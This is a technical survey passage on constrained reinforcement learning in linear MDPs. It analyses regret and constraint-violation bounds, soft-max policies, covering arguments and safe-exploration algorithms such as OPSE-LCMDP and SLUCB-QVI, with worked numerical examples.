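α = K log A / (2(1 + H + 2H/ρ)), η = 2/(ρ√K).

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

Regret(K) and Soft violation(K) are both at most Õ(√(d³H³T)) = Õ(√(d³H⁴K)).

This is the same order as the regret of LSVI-UCB without a constraint. The Slater margin ρ matters less than it does for OPDOP. It adds a term of order H²√K/ρ to the regret, but this term exceeds the main one only when ρ is below about d^{−3/2}. The margin changes the violation bound by at most a constant factor.

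The paper describes this bound as better than OPDOP's dH³√K by a factor of H but worse by a factor of √d. When d is larger than H, it has no advantage in H over the sharper form of OPDOP's bound and is still worse by √d. The extra √d comes from the covering argument.

The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any fixed price Y between 0 and 2H/ρ:

Regret(K) + Y Σ_k (b − V_g(π_k)) ≤ Y²/(2η) + ηH²K/2 + E₁ + E₂.

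E₁ is the total amount by which the value of π*, with utility weighted by the current dual variable Y_k, exceeds the agent's estimates. E₂ is the total amount by which those estimates overstate the values of the policies the agent plays, with the utility part multiplied by Y. Setting Y = 0 gives the regret bound. Setting Y = 2H/ρ and applying the same duality argument as for OPDOP gives the violation bound. With the stated η, the first two terms add up to at most order H²√K/ρ. If the bonuses are large enough to cover the regression errors, E₂ is at most (1 + Y) times a sum of bonuses, and this sum is of order √(d³H⁴K).

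### Why a greedy policy breaks the proof

As in LSVI-UCB, the agent computes its regression targets from the same data that it fits, so the proof needs an error bound for every value function the agent might have produced. Covering numbers provide one. An ε-cover of a class of functions is a finite set such that every function in the class lies within ε of some member of the set, at every state. The covering number N is the size of the smallest ε-cover. If the error bound for each member fails with probability at most δ/N, then all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and every other function in the class inherits its neighbour's bound up to a small correction. The squared regression error after k episodes, measured relative to Λ_h, is then at most of order

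H² [ d log K + log(N/δ) ] + k²ε².

With ε = dH/k, the last term is only d²H². N may be exponentially large because it appears inside a logarithm. For example, a ball of radius R in d dimensions has an ε-cover with at most (1 + 2R/ε)^d points, and the logarithm of this bound is d log(1 + 2R/ε).

In LSVI-UCB, a weight vector with d entries and a matrix with d² entries determine each Q-function. Jin and colleagues cover the two separately, with a finer grid for the matrix because it appears under a square root, which magnifies small differences. The logarithm of the covering number is of order d² log K, which is why β has to be of order dH. Greedy action selection doesn't require a larger cover, because if two Q-functions differ by at most ε everywhere, so do their maxima over actions.

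With a constraint, the agent chooses the action that maximises Q̂_r + YQ̂_g, but it also needs Q̂_r and Q̂_g separately at that action, because the dual update uses the utility. In the problem where action A has reward 1 and utility 0 and action B has reward 0 and utility 1, the greedy agent switches from A to B when Y rises from 0.99 to 1.01. Its composite value rises only from 1 to 1.01, but its utility jumps from 0 to 1 and its reward falls from 1 to 0. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar example in which tiny changes to the Q-functions and to Y switch the action.

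This jump breaks the argument when there are many states, though it would be harmless with a single state, where a few evenly spaced numbers cover every value between 0 and 1. Let the state x be a number between 0 and 1, and change the reward of action A to x. The greedy agent now plays A where x > Y and B where x < Y, so its utility is 0 above Y and 1 below it. For any two values of Y between 0 and 1, the utility functions differ by 1 at the states between them. No finite set of functions comes within less than ½ of all of them, so the covering number is infinite even though two features describe the whole problem.

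### How the soft-max policy repairs it

At Y = 1.01 in the original two-action problem, the soft-max agent plays A with probability 1/(1 + e^{0.01α}), which is about 0.475 for α = 10 and about 0.00005 for α = 1000. At Y = 0.99 the probabilities are about 0.525 and 0.99995. Moving Y from 1.01 to 0.99 therefore changes the agent's utility by 0.05 at the lower inverse temperature and by almost 1 at the higher one.

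In general, if the composite values change by at most u, the action probabilities change by at most 2αu in total. Close Q-functions and close prices therefore give close value functions, as long as the grid is fine enough. To approximate the values to within ε, the proof needs a grid of resolution

ε′ = ε / ( 2αH(1 + H + 2H/ρ) + 1 ).

A small α makes the covering easier but lowers the reward. The soft-max policy can fall short of the best action by up to (log A)/α at each step, so E₁ can be as large as KH(log A)/α. In LSVI-UCB the corresponding term is never positive. With the α of the theorem, E₁ is at most 2H(1 + H + 2H/ρ), which does not grow with K.

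Such a large α is acceptable because it affects the bound only through log N. It makes the grid finer by a factor of about HK log A, which adds only about d² log(HK log A) to log N, and the Õ notation hides this change. Even α = K¹⁰ would change log N only by a constant factor. The argument fails only when α is infinite. Soft-max policies have since become a common tool for linear CMDPs. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also combines them with a cover of composite Q-functions, and the logarithm of the cover's size is of order d².

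However, the policy is nearly greedy at the inverse temperature in the theorem. Suppose the agent knows all the values in the two-action problem, with K = 10,000 and ρ = 0.5. The formulas then give α ≈ 578 and η = 0.04. Within about 60 episodes, the dual variable reaches 1 and the agent starts to alternate, playing A with probability 0.997 in one episode and 0.003 in the next. The soft violation stays near 25, but the hard violation reaches about 2,500, almost the same as for the greedy agent.

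The proof does not require this choice of α. With α of order √K, the term E₁ would be of order √K, which the regret bound already allows. With α = √K = 100 and the same η, the agent in this example settles on the equal mixture of A and B, and its hard violation stops growing at about 25. This calculation assumes known values, and the theorem does not bound hard violation for either choice of α.

A greedy policy can also work if the agent rounds its weights and matrices to the nearest grid point before it picks the greedy action, so that only finitely many policies are possible. Ghosh and colleagues describe this method, which comes from research on zero-sum games, but they object that rounding takes extra computation, that it may be impractical outside linear models, and that a greedy policy can be far from the optimal mixture in any single episode. The last objection applies almost as strongly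 to a soft-max policy with α proportional to K, as the two-action problem shows.

### Tightening the threshold

An agent can remove the soft violation by using a stricter constraint than the one it must satisfy. Ghosh and colleagues run the same algorithm with the threshold raised from b to b + ζ and the dual variable capped at 4H/ρ. They set ζ to the violation bound divided by K, which is of order √(d³H⁴/K). Over the run, the stricter threshold adds Kζ to the required utility, which cancels the violation that the theorem allows.

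To find what this costs in reward, mix the visiting probabilities of π* with those of the Slater policy π̄, giving π̄ a weight of ζ/ρ. The mixture has expected utility of at least

(1 − ζ/ρ) b + (ζ/ρ)(b + ρ) = b + ζ,

so it meets the stricter threshold, and it earns at most Hζ/ρ less than π*. Over K episodes the loss is KHζ/ρ, which is H/ρ times the original regret bound. The paper reports the result as Õ(√(d³H⁵T)), leaving out the factor 1/ρ. The agent thus pays more when the margin is small.

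The argument requires ζ ≤ ρ/2, so K must be at least of order d³H⁴/ρ². For ten features, 100 steps and a margin of 10, that is about a billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also bounds only soft violation. In two places the appendix puts the positive part inside the sum over episodes, which would bound hard violation, but the theorem it relies on controls only the positive part of the total.

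### How many episodes the bound requires

Dividing the regret bound by K gives the average loss per episode, √(d³H⁴/K). To bring this down to ε, the agent needs about

K = d³H⁴/ε²

episodes, or d³H⁵/ε² steps. Ghosh and colleagues state that d³H³/ε² episodes and d³H⁴/ε² samples are enough, which is one factor of H fewer in each case. Putting their number of episodes into their own theorem gives an average loss of √H·ε, so the larger numbers are the correct ones.

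The difference is large for long episodes. With ten features, 100 steps per episode and ε = 1, which is 1% of the maximum reward, the theorem requires 100 billion episodes, while the paper's remark suggests one billion.

Both figures are for a mixture that draws one of the K policies at random for each episode. The expected reward and utility of this mixture equal the averages over the run, so both its errors are at most ε. An agent that draws a single policy and keeps it has no such guarantee. In the two-action problem, about half the time it would end up with a policy that almost always plays A.

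Converting a sample-complexity guarantee into a regret bound is less efficient than the reverse. An agent could explore for on the order of 1/ε² episodes to find a policy with error ε, then use that policy from then on. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this gives regret of order T^{2/3} instead of √T.

### A test on job scheduling

Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small scheduling problem. Each episode starts with nine jobs and lasts ten steps. At each step the agent either waits or sends two jobs to a machine, which completes both with probability 0.8, one with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. Sending jobs reduces the reward by 0.9 in steps 3 to 6 and by 0.2 in the other steps. The utility is half the number of completed jobs, and its expected total must be at least 4, so on average at most one job can be left.

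They ran the algorithm ten times for 200,000 episodes. Average regret grew roughly as √K, while the average cumulative violation oscillated and approached zero. They attribute the oscillation to the dual variable, which makes the agent more cautious after the violation grows and less cautious after it shrinks.

The experiment is weak evidence for the theory. With ten states and two actions, the features only indicate which of 20 state-action pairs occurred, so the agent was effectively using a table and never had to generalise. The run was also too short to test the bound. For d = 20, H = 10 and K = 200,000, √(d³H⁴K) is 4 million, while regret cannot exceed HK = 2 million.

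The experiment used a Slater margin of ρ = 1, which is impossible in this problem. Completing all nine jobs gives a utility of only 4.5, so no policy can exceed the threshold by more than 0.5. The error probably did little harm, because the dual variable's cap of 20 was still well above Y*. A policy that sends jobs only in the six steps where doing so loses little reward gives up at most 1.2 in total and exceeds the threshold by about 0.38, so Y* is at most about 3.2.

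The later paper *Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (2026) controls hard violation when rewards and constraints are fixed. It introduces APMPO, another model-free algorithm for large state spaces, and measures both regret and violation without letting good episodes offset bad ones. APMPO's bounds grow as √K with a Slater margin and as K^{3/4} without one, according to the comparison in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*.

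### Losses chosen by an adversary

The algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff bases each policy on its current estimate of the reward, which makes sense only if the reward stays the same. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), from the team behind PD-POWERS, studies linear MDPs in which an adversary chooses a new loss function before every episode and reveals it afterwards. The agent has to keep a cost below a limit, and it observes noisy samples of this cost only for the state-action pairs it visits. Yu, Bae and Lee prove bounds of Õ(K^{3/4}) on both regret and soft violation, the first sublinear bounds for this setting.

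An agent that cannot foresee the next loss has to rely on past ones, so its policy is a soft-max of the sum of all recent Q-functions. This creates a new problem for the covering argument, because LSVI-UCB truncates its estimates at H, and a sum of k truncated functions does not have the same simple form. Describing the sum could take k times as many parameters.

Yu and colleagues avoid the cut-off with a technique that Cassel and Rosenberg developed for unconstrained problems. They multiply each feature vector φ by

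σ( log K − β_w √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which increases smoothly from 0 to 1, and β_w is a large constant. Where the agent has plenty of data, the factor is close to 1 and nothing changes. Where data are few, the factor is close to 0, which keeps the estimates small without any cut-off. The agent holds Λ fixed in this factor and in the bonus until its determinant has doubled at some step, then starts a new epoch with a uniform policy. Within an epoch, the sum of all past Q-functions depends on a single vector and a single matrix, just like one Q-function.

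The remaining difficulty is the mixing step, in which the agent adds a little uniform randomness to its policy. PD-POWERS does this in every episode to keep the dual variable under control, and Yu and colleagues could do so freely because regression in linear mixture models needs no covering argument. In a linear MDP, mixing followed by an exponential update gives a policy of the form

π_k ∝ Σ_i ζ_i exp( −α Σ_{j=k−i}^{k−1} Q̂^j ),

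which Yu and colleagues call a weighted LogSumExp soft-max. Here Q̂^j is the composite estimate from episode j, and the weights ζ_i themselves depend on past estimates. They show that after n mixing steps the logarithm of the covering number is of order n²d². If the agent mixed in every episode, this would be K²d², and the bound would be useless.

Their solution is to mix only once every K^B episodes. This leaves K^{1−B} mixing steps. The bonus grows in proportion to that number, so the regret is of order K^{1−B} · √K = K^{3/2−B}. However, mixing less often weakens the control over the dual variable and allows a violation of order K^B. Setting B = 3/4 makes the two exponents equal, so both regret and violation are of order K^{3/4}.

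The rate omits large factors. The violation bound contains the term dH⁵K^{3/4}/ρ. With d = 10 features, H = 10 steps and a margin of ρ = 5, this term is smaller than the trivial bound HK only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. Yu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the job-scheduling problem with adversarial losses, for 100,000 episodes and ten random seeds. Regret grew sublinearly, and the violation rose quickly at first, then fell to zero.

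### Reaching √K without mixing

Yu, Wei and Lee later closed the gap to √K in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*. They allow the adversary to choose the costs as well as the losses and reveal both in full after each episode. Their bound, for regret and for soft violation, is

Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴ ).

A variant of the algorithm has the same bound for hard violation. Neither version needs the Slater condition, and ρ does not appear in the bounds. Regret is measured against the best single policy that meets the constraint under every episode's cost function. This restriction is necessary because Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation when the comparison policy has to meet the constraint only on average over the run.

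The algorithm keeps the contracted features and the epochs. Its policy is a plain soft-max of accumulated estimates,

π_{k+1}(a | x) ∝ exp{ −(1/s_k) Σ_τ [ Q̂_f^τ(x, a) + Y_τ Q̂_g^τ(x, a) ] },

where f is the loss, g is the cost and the sum runs over the current epoch. The scale s_k is proportional to √(Σ_τ (1 + Y_τ)²), so it adapts to the prices so far, and large prices cannot blow up the exponent. This is a form of follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a standard method of online learning. The error it contributes is at most of order √K + √(Σ_k Y_k²), with a factor of log A. Unlike the analysis in the earlier paper, this bound contains no KL divergence, so the agent no longer needs mixing to keep one finite.

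The dual update then has to compensate for √(Σ_k Y_k²). The agent keeps a running total Z of the estimated violation and computes the price from it:

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + V̂_g^k − b − R_k, Y_k = c · exp(cZ_k), with c of order 1/(H√K) for large K.

The adaptive regulariser R_k is, apart from a small constant, proportional to Y_k/√(Σ_{τ≤k} Y_τ²). Multiplied by Y_k and summed over all episodes, it comes to at least a multiple of √(Σ_k Y_k²), which is enough to cancel the error from the policy update. What remains is

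Regret(K) + exp(cZ_{K+1}) ≤ Õ(√K).

The exponential is positive, so the regret is at most Õ(√K). The bound on the violation follows from the regret being at least −HK. This implies that exp(cZ_{K+1}) is at most about HK, so Z_{K+1} is at most log(HK)/c, which is of order H√K up to logarithms. The sum of the R_k is also of order √K, so the violation is too. This argument uses neither strong duality nor a strictly safe policy.

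Letting the dual variable grow exponentially brings back the covering problem in another form. The policy depends on the dual variable, so log N grows with the logarithm of the dual variable's largest possible value. If that value were exponential in K, log N would be of order d²K. Ghosh and colleagues capped the dual variable at 2H/ρ for this reason, and they observed that such a cap rules out arguments that infer the violation from the dual variable's size. Yu, Wei and Lee instead cap it at K⁸, which makes log N of order d² log K. They prove that, with high probability and for large enough K, the dual variable never reaches the cap, so it still reflects the whole violation.

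In the variant for hard violation, where Z accumulates only positive estimated violations, the policy update also sets the penalty weight to zero in any episode whose estimated cost is within the limit. Without this change, cautious episodes could again offset unsafe ones.

The leading term √(d³H⁴K) is the same as for LSVI-UCB and for the algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, so the stronger guarantees do not worsen the main rate. The constants, however, are large. In the printed algorithm, the bonus coefficient is 187dH√(log(2HK/δ)), where δ is the permitted failure probability, and the contraction of the features depends on this coefficient. With the 20 features and ten steps of the job-scheduling problem, the agent would have to visit a state-action pair several hundred billion times before the contraction factor rose above one half. Until then, its estimates for that pair would contain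 almost no information about losses or costs.

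## Satisfying the constraint in every episode from a known safe policy

A hard violation bound of order √K still allows an agent to miss the threshold in many early episodes. Raising the threshold, as Ghosh and colleagues did in 2022, eliminates only the net violation over the whole run. To avoid violations in every episode, the agent has to start with a policy already known to satisfy the constraint.

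Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that one known safe policy is enough to satisfy the constraint in every episode of a linear constrained MDP (CMDP), with high probability. Their algorithm has regret of order √K, and its computational complexity is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states. They describe it as the first method for linear CMDPs with all of these properties.

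The approach comes from tabular problems. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives the agent a strictly safe policy to play until it has enough data to choose better policies by linear programming. The linear program grows with the number of states, so larger problems need another way to choose the policy.

### The rule in a one-step problem

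Kitamura and colleagues start with a linear bandit, a problem with a single step and no states. Each action a is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. Its mean reward is ⟨θ_r, a⟩ and its mean utility is ⟨θ_g, a⟩, and the agent observes both with noise. A policy π is a probability distribution over actions, and its expected utility g_π must be at least b. The agent knows a policy π_safe and a margin ρ such that the expected utility of π_safe is at least b + ρ.

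Ridge regression gives estimates r̂_π and ĝ_π. The agent measures its uncertainty about a policy by the average elliptical bonus over the policy's actions,

β_π = E_{a∼π} [ √(aᵀΛ⁻¹a) ].

With high probability, both estimates lie within C_u β_π of the truth for every policy, where C_u is of order √d. Each round then follows one of two rules:

- If C_u β_{π_safe} > ρ/2, play π_safe.
- Otherwise, play the policy with the highest r̂_π + C_r β_π among those that satisfy ĝ_π − C_u β_π ≥ b.

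The optimistic estimate of reward makes the agent favor policies it knows little about. The pessimistic estimate of utility never exceeds the true utility, so every policy that passes the test is safe. The first rule is necessary because there may be no policy that passes early in the run. Once C_u β_{π_safe} ≤ ρ/2, the pessimistic utility of π_safe is at least b + ρ − 2C_u β_{π_safe} ≥ b, so π_safe passes.

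The problem with actions A and B illustrates this. A earns only reward, B earns only utility, and b = 0.5. Let π_safe always play B, so that ρ = 0.5. An action the agent has played n times has a bonus of 1/√(1 + n). Take C_u = 4, which is about what the formula gives for this problem over 20,000 rounds, and suppose the estimates happen to be exact.

| Past plays of B | Past plays of A | Pessimistic utility of always playing B | Highest probability of A that passes |
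|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | No policy passes |
| 255 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 624 | 99 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 9,999 | 6,399 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

At first, even π_safe fails the test. After playing B 255 times, the agent may play A with a probability of up to 5%. Each play of A reduces the uncertainty about its utility, which raises this limit towards its true value of 50%. An agent that follows the two rules comes close to the values in the last two rows after about 700 and 16,000 rounds, respectively.

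### Why a few plays of the safe policy are enough

Whenever the first rule applies, β_{π_safe} is above ρ/(2C_u), so the round adds more than ρ²/(4C_u²) to the sum of the squared bonuses of the policies played. The elliptical potential lemma limits this sum to order d log K over the whole run. Dividing one by the other gives at most

32 d C_u² log(2K/δ) / ρ²

plays of π_safe, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The count is logarithmic in K, or log-squared if one includes the logarithm in C_u². In the example, with δ = 0.01, the bound is about 62,000, although the actual number is 255. The bound is loose here because it also has to cover safe policies that spread their actions over many directions.

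The pessimistic test can also exclude the optimal policy π*. To account for the lost reward, the proof uses a mixture that plays π_safe with weight w and π* otherwise. The mixture's true utility is at least b + wρ, and its pessimistic utility is at most 2C_u β_mix lower, so it passes the test if wρ ≥ 2C_u β_mix. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mixture earns at most w less than π*. With the smallest w that satisfies the condition, the loss is at most (2C_u/ρ) β_mix. The agent can offset this loss by adding it to the reward bonus, which gives C_r = C_u(1 + 2/ρ). The agent never has to compute the mixture.

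Summing the bonuses gives a regret of order C_r √(dK), plus the regret from playing π_safe. Since C_u is of order √d, the total is Õ(d√K/ρ + d²/ρ²). The paper's simplified bound has √(d³K)/ρ instead of d√K/ρ, which is a factor of √d larger than its general formula implies.

### Choosing a policy over several steps

In an MDP, the second rule becomes a hard optimisation problem. The agent computes optimistic and pessimistic values backwards from the last step, and it has to clip them at each step to keep them within a sensible range. Clipped values are no longer linear in the probabilities with which a policy visits states and actions, so the agent can't use the linear program or strong duality, which both rely on that linearity.

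Kitamura and colleagues avoid the full problem by searching a family of policies with a single parameter, the price Y. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP (Optimistic-Pessimistic Softmax Exploration for Linear CMDPs), computes three functions for each price it tries:

- Q̄_r is the reward plus an optimistic estimate of future reward, with a small extra reward for randomness.
- Q̲_g is the utility plus a pessimistic estimate of future utility.
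- Q̄_b is an additional exploration bonus Bβ plus an optimistic estimate of its future total. It makes up for the reward lost to pessimism, as the larger C_r does in the bandit.

These define the policy

π^Y(a | x) ∝ exp{ (1/κ) [ Q̄_r(x, a) + Q̄_b(x, a) + Y Q̲_g(x, a) ] }.

The temperature κ shrinks as 1/√K. A high price favours utility and a low one favours reward and exploration. Before each episode, the agent takes these steps:

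1. It computes the policy for the highest allowed price, Y_max, which is of order dH⁴/ρ². If the pessimistic utility of this policy is below b, the agent plays π_safe.
2. Otherwise, it tests the policy for Y = 0 and plays it if it passes.
3. If that policy fails, the agent repeatedly halves the interval between a price that fails and a higher price that passes. It then plays the policy for the higher price.

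So the agent plays either π_safe or a policy that has passed the pessimistic test. The soft-max form and the limit Y_max also keep the covering number small, so the regression error bounds hold for every multiplier the agent might try.

The policy for Y_max passes whenever the expected total bonus under π_safe is at most ρ/(4C_u), where C_u is now of order dH. This condition on the algorithm's uncertainty about π_safe is used only in the proof, and the algorithm does not check it directly. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the number of episodes that use π_safe by order d³H⁴/ρ², up to logarithmic factors.

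This step relies on monotonicity, meaning that raising Y never lowers the utility of the resulting policy. This holds for exact values but not always for estimated ones, so the halving search may miss the lowest value of Y that passes, although the paper describes it as finding that value. The regret proof only requires the final two values of Y to be so close that the chosen policy's pessimistic utility is barely above b. If it were well above b, the agent could be giving up reward for unneeded safety.

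### Where the exponential cost arose

The two values of Y must be extremely close. A small change in Y alters the policy at the last step, which changes the estimated values for the step before, and so on back to the start. At each step, the regression can magnify a difference by a factor of up to K, and the soft-max policy can magnify it further. Over H steps, a change of ε in Y can change the estimated utility by about (KH)^H · ε. The paper uses this as shorthand for an expression with a larger base that also depends on d and ρ.

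Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, derived a similar exponential bound. Their algorithm also searches for a suitable Lagrange multiplier within each episode, and it achieves regret and hard violation of order √K. According to *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, the algorithm does not need the Slater condition but is computationally inefficient. Kitamura and colleagues give its computational complexity as K^H.

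For 10,000 episodes of ten steps, (KH)^H is 10⁵⁰. Searching through evenly spaced values of the multiplier would require trying roughly that many. Bisection needs only about 166 halvings, the base-2 logarithm of 10⁵⁰.

The 2024 algorithm would violate the constraint even with unlimited computing power. It checks the constraint using an optimistic estimate of utility, so it accepts any policy that could be safe given the data, including some that are unsafe. Methods that change the Lagrange multiplier by a small step after each episode can also violate the constraint repeatedly, because when the agent finds that its policy was unsafe, the multiplier may rise too little to make the next policy safe.

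### The regret bound

With high probability, OPSE-LCMDP satisfies V_g(π_k) ≥ b in every episode k, and

Regret(K) = Õ( √(d³H⁴K) + √(d⁵H⁸K)/ρ + d³H⁴/ρ² ).

The first term is the regret of LSVI-UCB without a constraint. The second comes from pessimism and is larger by a factor of dH²/ρ, which equals the size of B, the multiplier of the additional bonus. An ordinary reward is at most 1, but the reward from this bonus can be as large as B, and the regret from estimating it grows in proportion.

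The third term comes from the episodes in which the agent is uncertain about π_safe. There are at most d³H⁴/ρ² of them, and each can lose up to H reward, so the term should probably be d³H⁵/ρ². The difference does not matter for large K.

With ten features, ten steps and a margin of 5, the agent may have to play π_safe about 400,000 times, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The regret bound falls below the trivial bound HK only after about 4 billion episodes.

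It is unclear how much of this could be avoided. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for bandits that makes a term of order 1/ρ² unavoidable. The factor 1/ρ in front of √K appears in all the earlier safe methods they review, but no one has proved that it is necessary. They think the dependence on d and H might be improvable.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward and utility functions and has to learn only the transitions. The authors call the extension to unknown reward and utility functions straightforward. Handling several constraints at once would be harder, because the dual variable would then be a vector and the agent could no longer find it by bisection.

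### Experiments on small problems

Kitamura and colleagues compared OPSE-LCMDP with the 2024 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues and with DOPE, a tabular method based on linear programming. They used three kinds of environment with four steps per episode and averaged the results over ten random seeds:

- random tabular problems with five states and three actions;
- a media-streaming problem with six states, in which a base station fills a device's buffer and has to limit its use of a fast, expensive service;
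- random linear MDPs with 100 states, three actions and five features.

The threshold was 60% of the highest achievable utility in the first two and 68% in the third. OPSE-LCMDP had sublinear regret and no violations in any of them, and it stopped playing π_safe after about 10,000 episodes. The 2024 algorithm also had sublinear regret, but its violation kept growing. DOPE was safe in the tabular problems, but the authors did not run it on the linear MDPs, where its linear program would have had 120,000 variables and matrices with at least 10¹⁰ entries.

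The authors set the parameters by hand to much less conservative values than the theorem requires, so these runs do not test it. In the media-streaming problem, for example, the largest possible margin is 1.6, so with the chosen C_u the proof requires B to be at least 20, but the experiment used B = 1. C_u was only 2, which is too small to guarantee that the utility estimates were pessimistic. The results suggest that the method can be safe in practice with far smaller bonuses than the proof requires, at least in problems of this size.

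### What the known policy has to provide

In some applications a safe policy is obvious. The base station, for example, can always use the slow service, which gives the maximum utility of 4 against a threshold of 2.4. In a randomly generated problem no policy is obviously safe, and finding a safe one would require exploration. Someone then has to establish the policy's safety using information from outside the learning process, such as the records of an existing controller.

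The known policy also needs to satisfy the constraint by a wide margin. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes the known policy's margin from the largest margin any policy can achieve. In the bound for OPSE-LCMDP, ρ is the known policy's margin. If an existing controller exceeds the threshold by 0.05 and another policy could exceed it by 5, the bound on the number of safe plays is 10,000 times larger with the existing controller than with the other policy.

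Kitamura and colleagues note that the agent does not need to know the margin ρ in advance, because it can estimate ρ by playing π_safe with little overhead. When the agent knows much less, only that a strictly safe policy exists, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* aims for a bounded total violation instead of none.

The known policy has to be safe from the fixed starting state x₁. The number of episodes in which the agent plays this policy also depends on x₁, and the authors leave starting states chosen by an adversary to future work. The linear model also has to be correct. Otherwise, the pessimistic estimate can exceed the true utility, and the agent may play an unsafe policy that passed the test.

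### Safe on average

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only expected utility. Kitamura and colleagues motivate their constraint with the example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a short time but must not drain its battery. A limit on expected energy use would still allow a policy that drains the battery on some flights and saves energy on others.

They also point out that an expected total can express a strict ban. If utility is −1 for every forbidden state-action pair and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0, a policy meets the constraint only if it has zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden pair. But their theorem does not cover this case, because no policy has a utility above 0, so the margin ρ is zero.

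A workable version must allow some failures. If the policy may enter forbidden pairs 0.01 times per episode on average, the margin is at most 0.01. With ten features and ten steps, the bound on the number of safe plays then rises to about 10¹¹.

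## Constraints at every step with known safe actions

A limit on expected total cost lets an agent take a dangerous action as long as it does so rarely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) imposes a stricter limit in a linear MDP, where every action must satisfy c_h(x, a) ≤ τ. The cost is linear in the features, c_h(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ_{c,h}⟩. The agent knows τ but not θ_{c,h}, and it observes the cost of each action with noise.

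This problem is easier than a CMDP in one respect. The limit removes some actions from each state, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, and an agent that knew the costs and transitions could find it by working backwards from the last step, without a dual variable or a soft-max policy. The hard part is learning which actions are allowed without ever taking a disallowed one.

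### How the agent certifies an action

Amani and colleagues' algorithm, SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration), is LSVI-UCB restricted to actions that pass a safety test. In every state x, the agent is given one safe action a₀(x) and its exact cost. That cost must be below the limit τ by a positive margin Δ_h(x) = τ − c_h(x, a₀(x)).

The known cost fixes θ_{c,h} in the direction of φ(x, a₀(x)), so the agent only has to estimate the part at right angles to it. It splits the features of any other action into a component along φ(x, a₀(x)), whose cost it knows, and a remainder φ⊥. Ridge regression on past costs gives an estimate θ̂ for the remainder, and with high probability the true parameter lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂. The highest cost that any parameter in the ellipsoid allows is

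known part + ⟨θ̂, φ⊥⟩ + β √( φ⊥ᵀ Λ⊥⁻¹ φ⊥ ),

where Λ⊥ is the regression matrix for the remainders. An action passes if this number is at most τ. The safe action has no remainder, so it passes from the start. In OPSE-LCMDP, by contrast, even the known safe policy can fail the test early on.

Knowing the cost of a safe action in every state is a strong assumption. If the features of the safe actions in different states span all d dimensions, the agent can solve a system of linear equations for θ_{c,h} and has nothing left to learn about safety. Amani and colleagues also consider an agent that knows the safe actions but not their costs. This agent plays a₀(x) between 16 log K/Δ² and 64 log K/Δ² times at each state and step to estimate the margin. With infinitely many states, however, it may never return to a state to repeat the safe action.

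### A safe set that grows

In an example with one state, one step and two features, the agent picks a number u between 0 and 1, which gives the feature vector (1 − u, u) and a reward of u. If θ_c = (0.1, 0.9), the cost is 0.1 + 0.8u, and with τ = 0.5 the safe choices are u ≤ 0.5. The agent knows that u = 0 costs 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.4, and has to learn only the second entry of θ_c.

With λ = 1, the confidence region for that entry is an interval of half-width w = β/√(1 + Σu²), where the sum runs over past plays. Take β = 4, which is about what the cost part of the theorem's formula gives for 10,000 plays, noise with standard deviation 0.5 and δ = 0.01. If the estimate happens to be exact, u passes the test when

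0.1(1 − u) + (0.9 + w)u ≤ 0.5, or u ≤ 0.4/(0.8 + w).

An agent that always plays the largest u that passes makes the following progress:

| Past plays (approximate) | Interval for the second entry of θ_c | Largest u that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 to 4.9 | 0.08 |
| 230 | −1.1 to 2.9 | 0.14 |
| 580 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 10,300 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.44 |

The agent learns little from cautious actions. Playing u = 0.08 adds about 0.007 to Σu², while playing u = 0.44 adds almost 0.2.

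### The enlarged bonus

The regret proof for LSVI-UCB needs estimates that are at least as high as the optimal values. A safety test can break this, because the best safe action may not have passed yet. SLUCB-QVI makes up for it by multiplying the exploration bonus on reward by

κ_h(x) = 1 + 2H/Δ_h(x).

The factor κ comes from the mixture argument behind the larger reward bonus in the linear bandit of Kitamura and colleagues, applied here to the features in a single state. Let m be the β term in the test for the best safe action a*, which is the uncertainty about that action's cost. Even if a* fails the test, an intermediate action passes, with features a fraction Δ/(Δ + 2m) of the way from those of a₀(x) to those of a*. Values are linear in the features and lie between 0 and H, so this action's value is at most 2mH/(Δ + 2m) below that of a*. The factor κ adds at least that much to the intermediate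 action's bonus.

The rest of the proof follows the one for LSVI-UCB. With κ the largest κ_h(x) over all states and steps, the agent satisfies the limit at every step with high probability, and

Regret(K) = Õ(κ√(d³H³T)) = Õ(κ√(d³H⁴K)).

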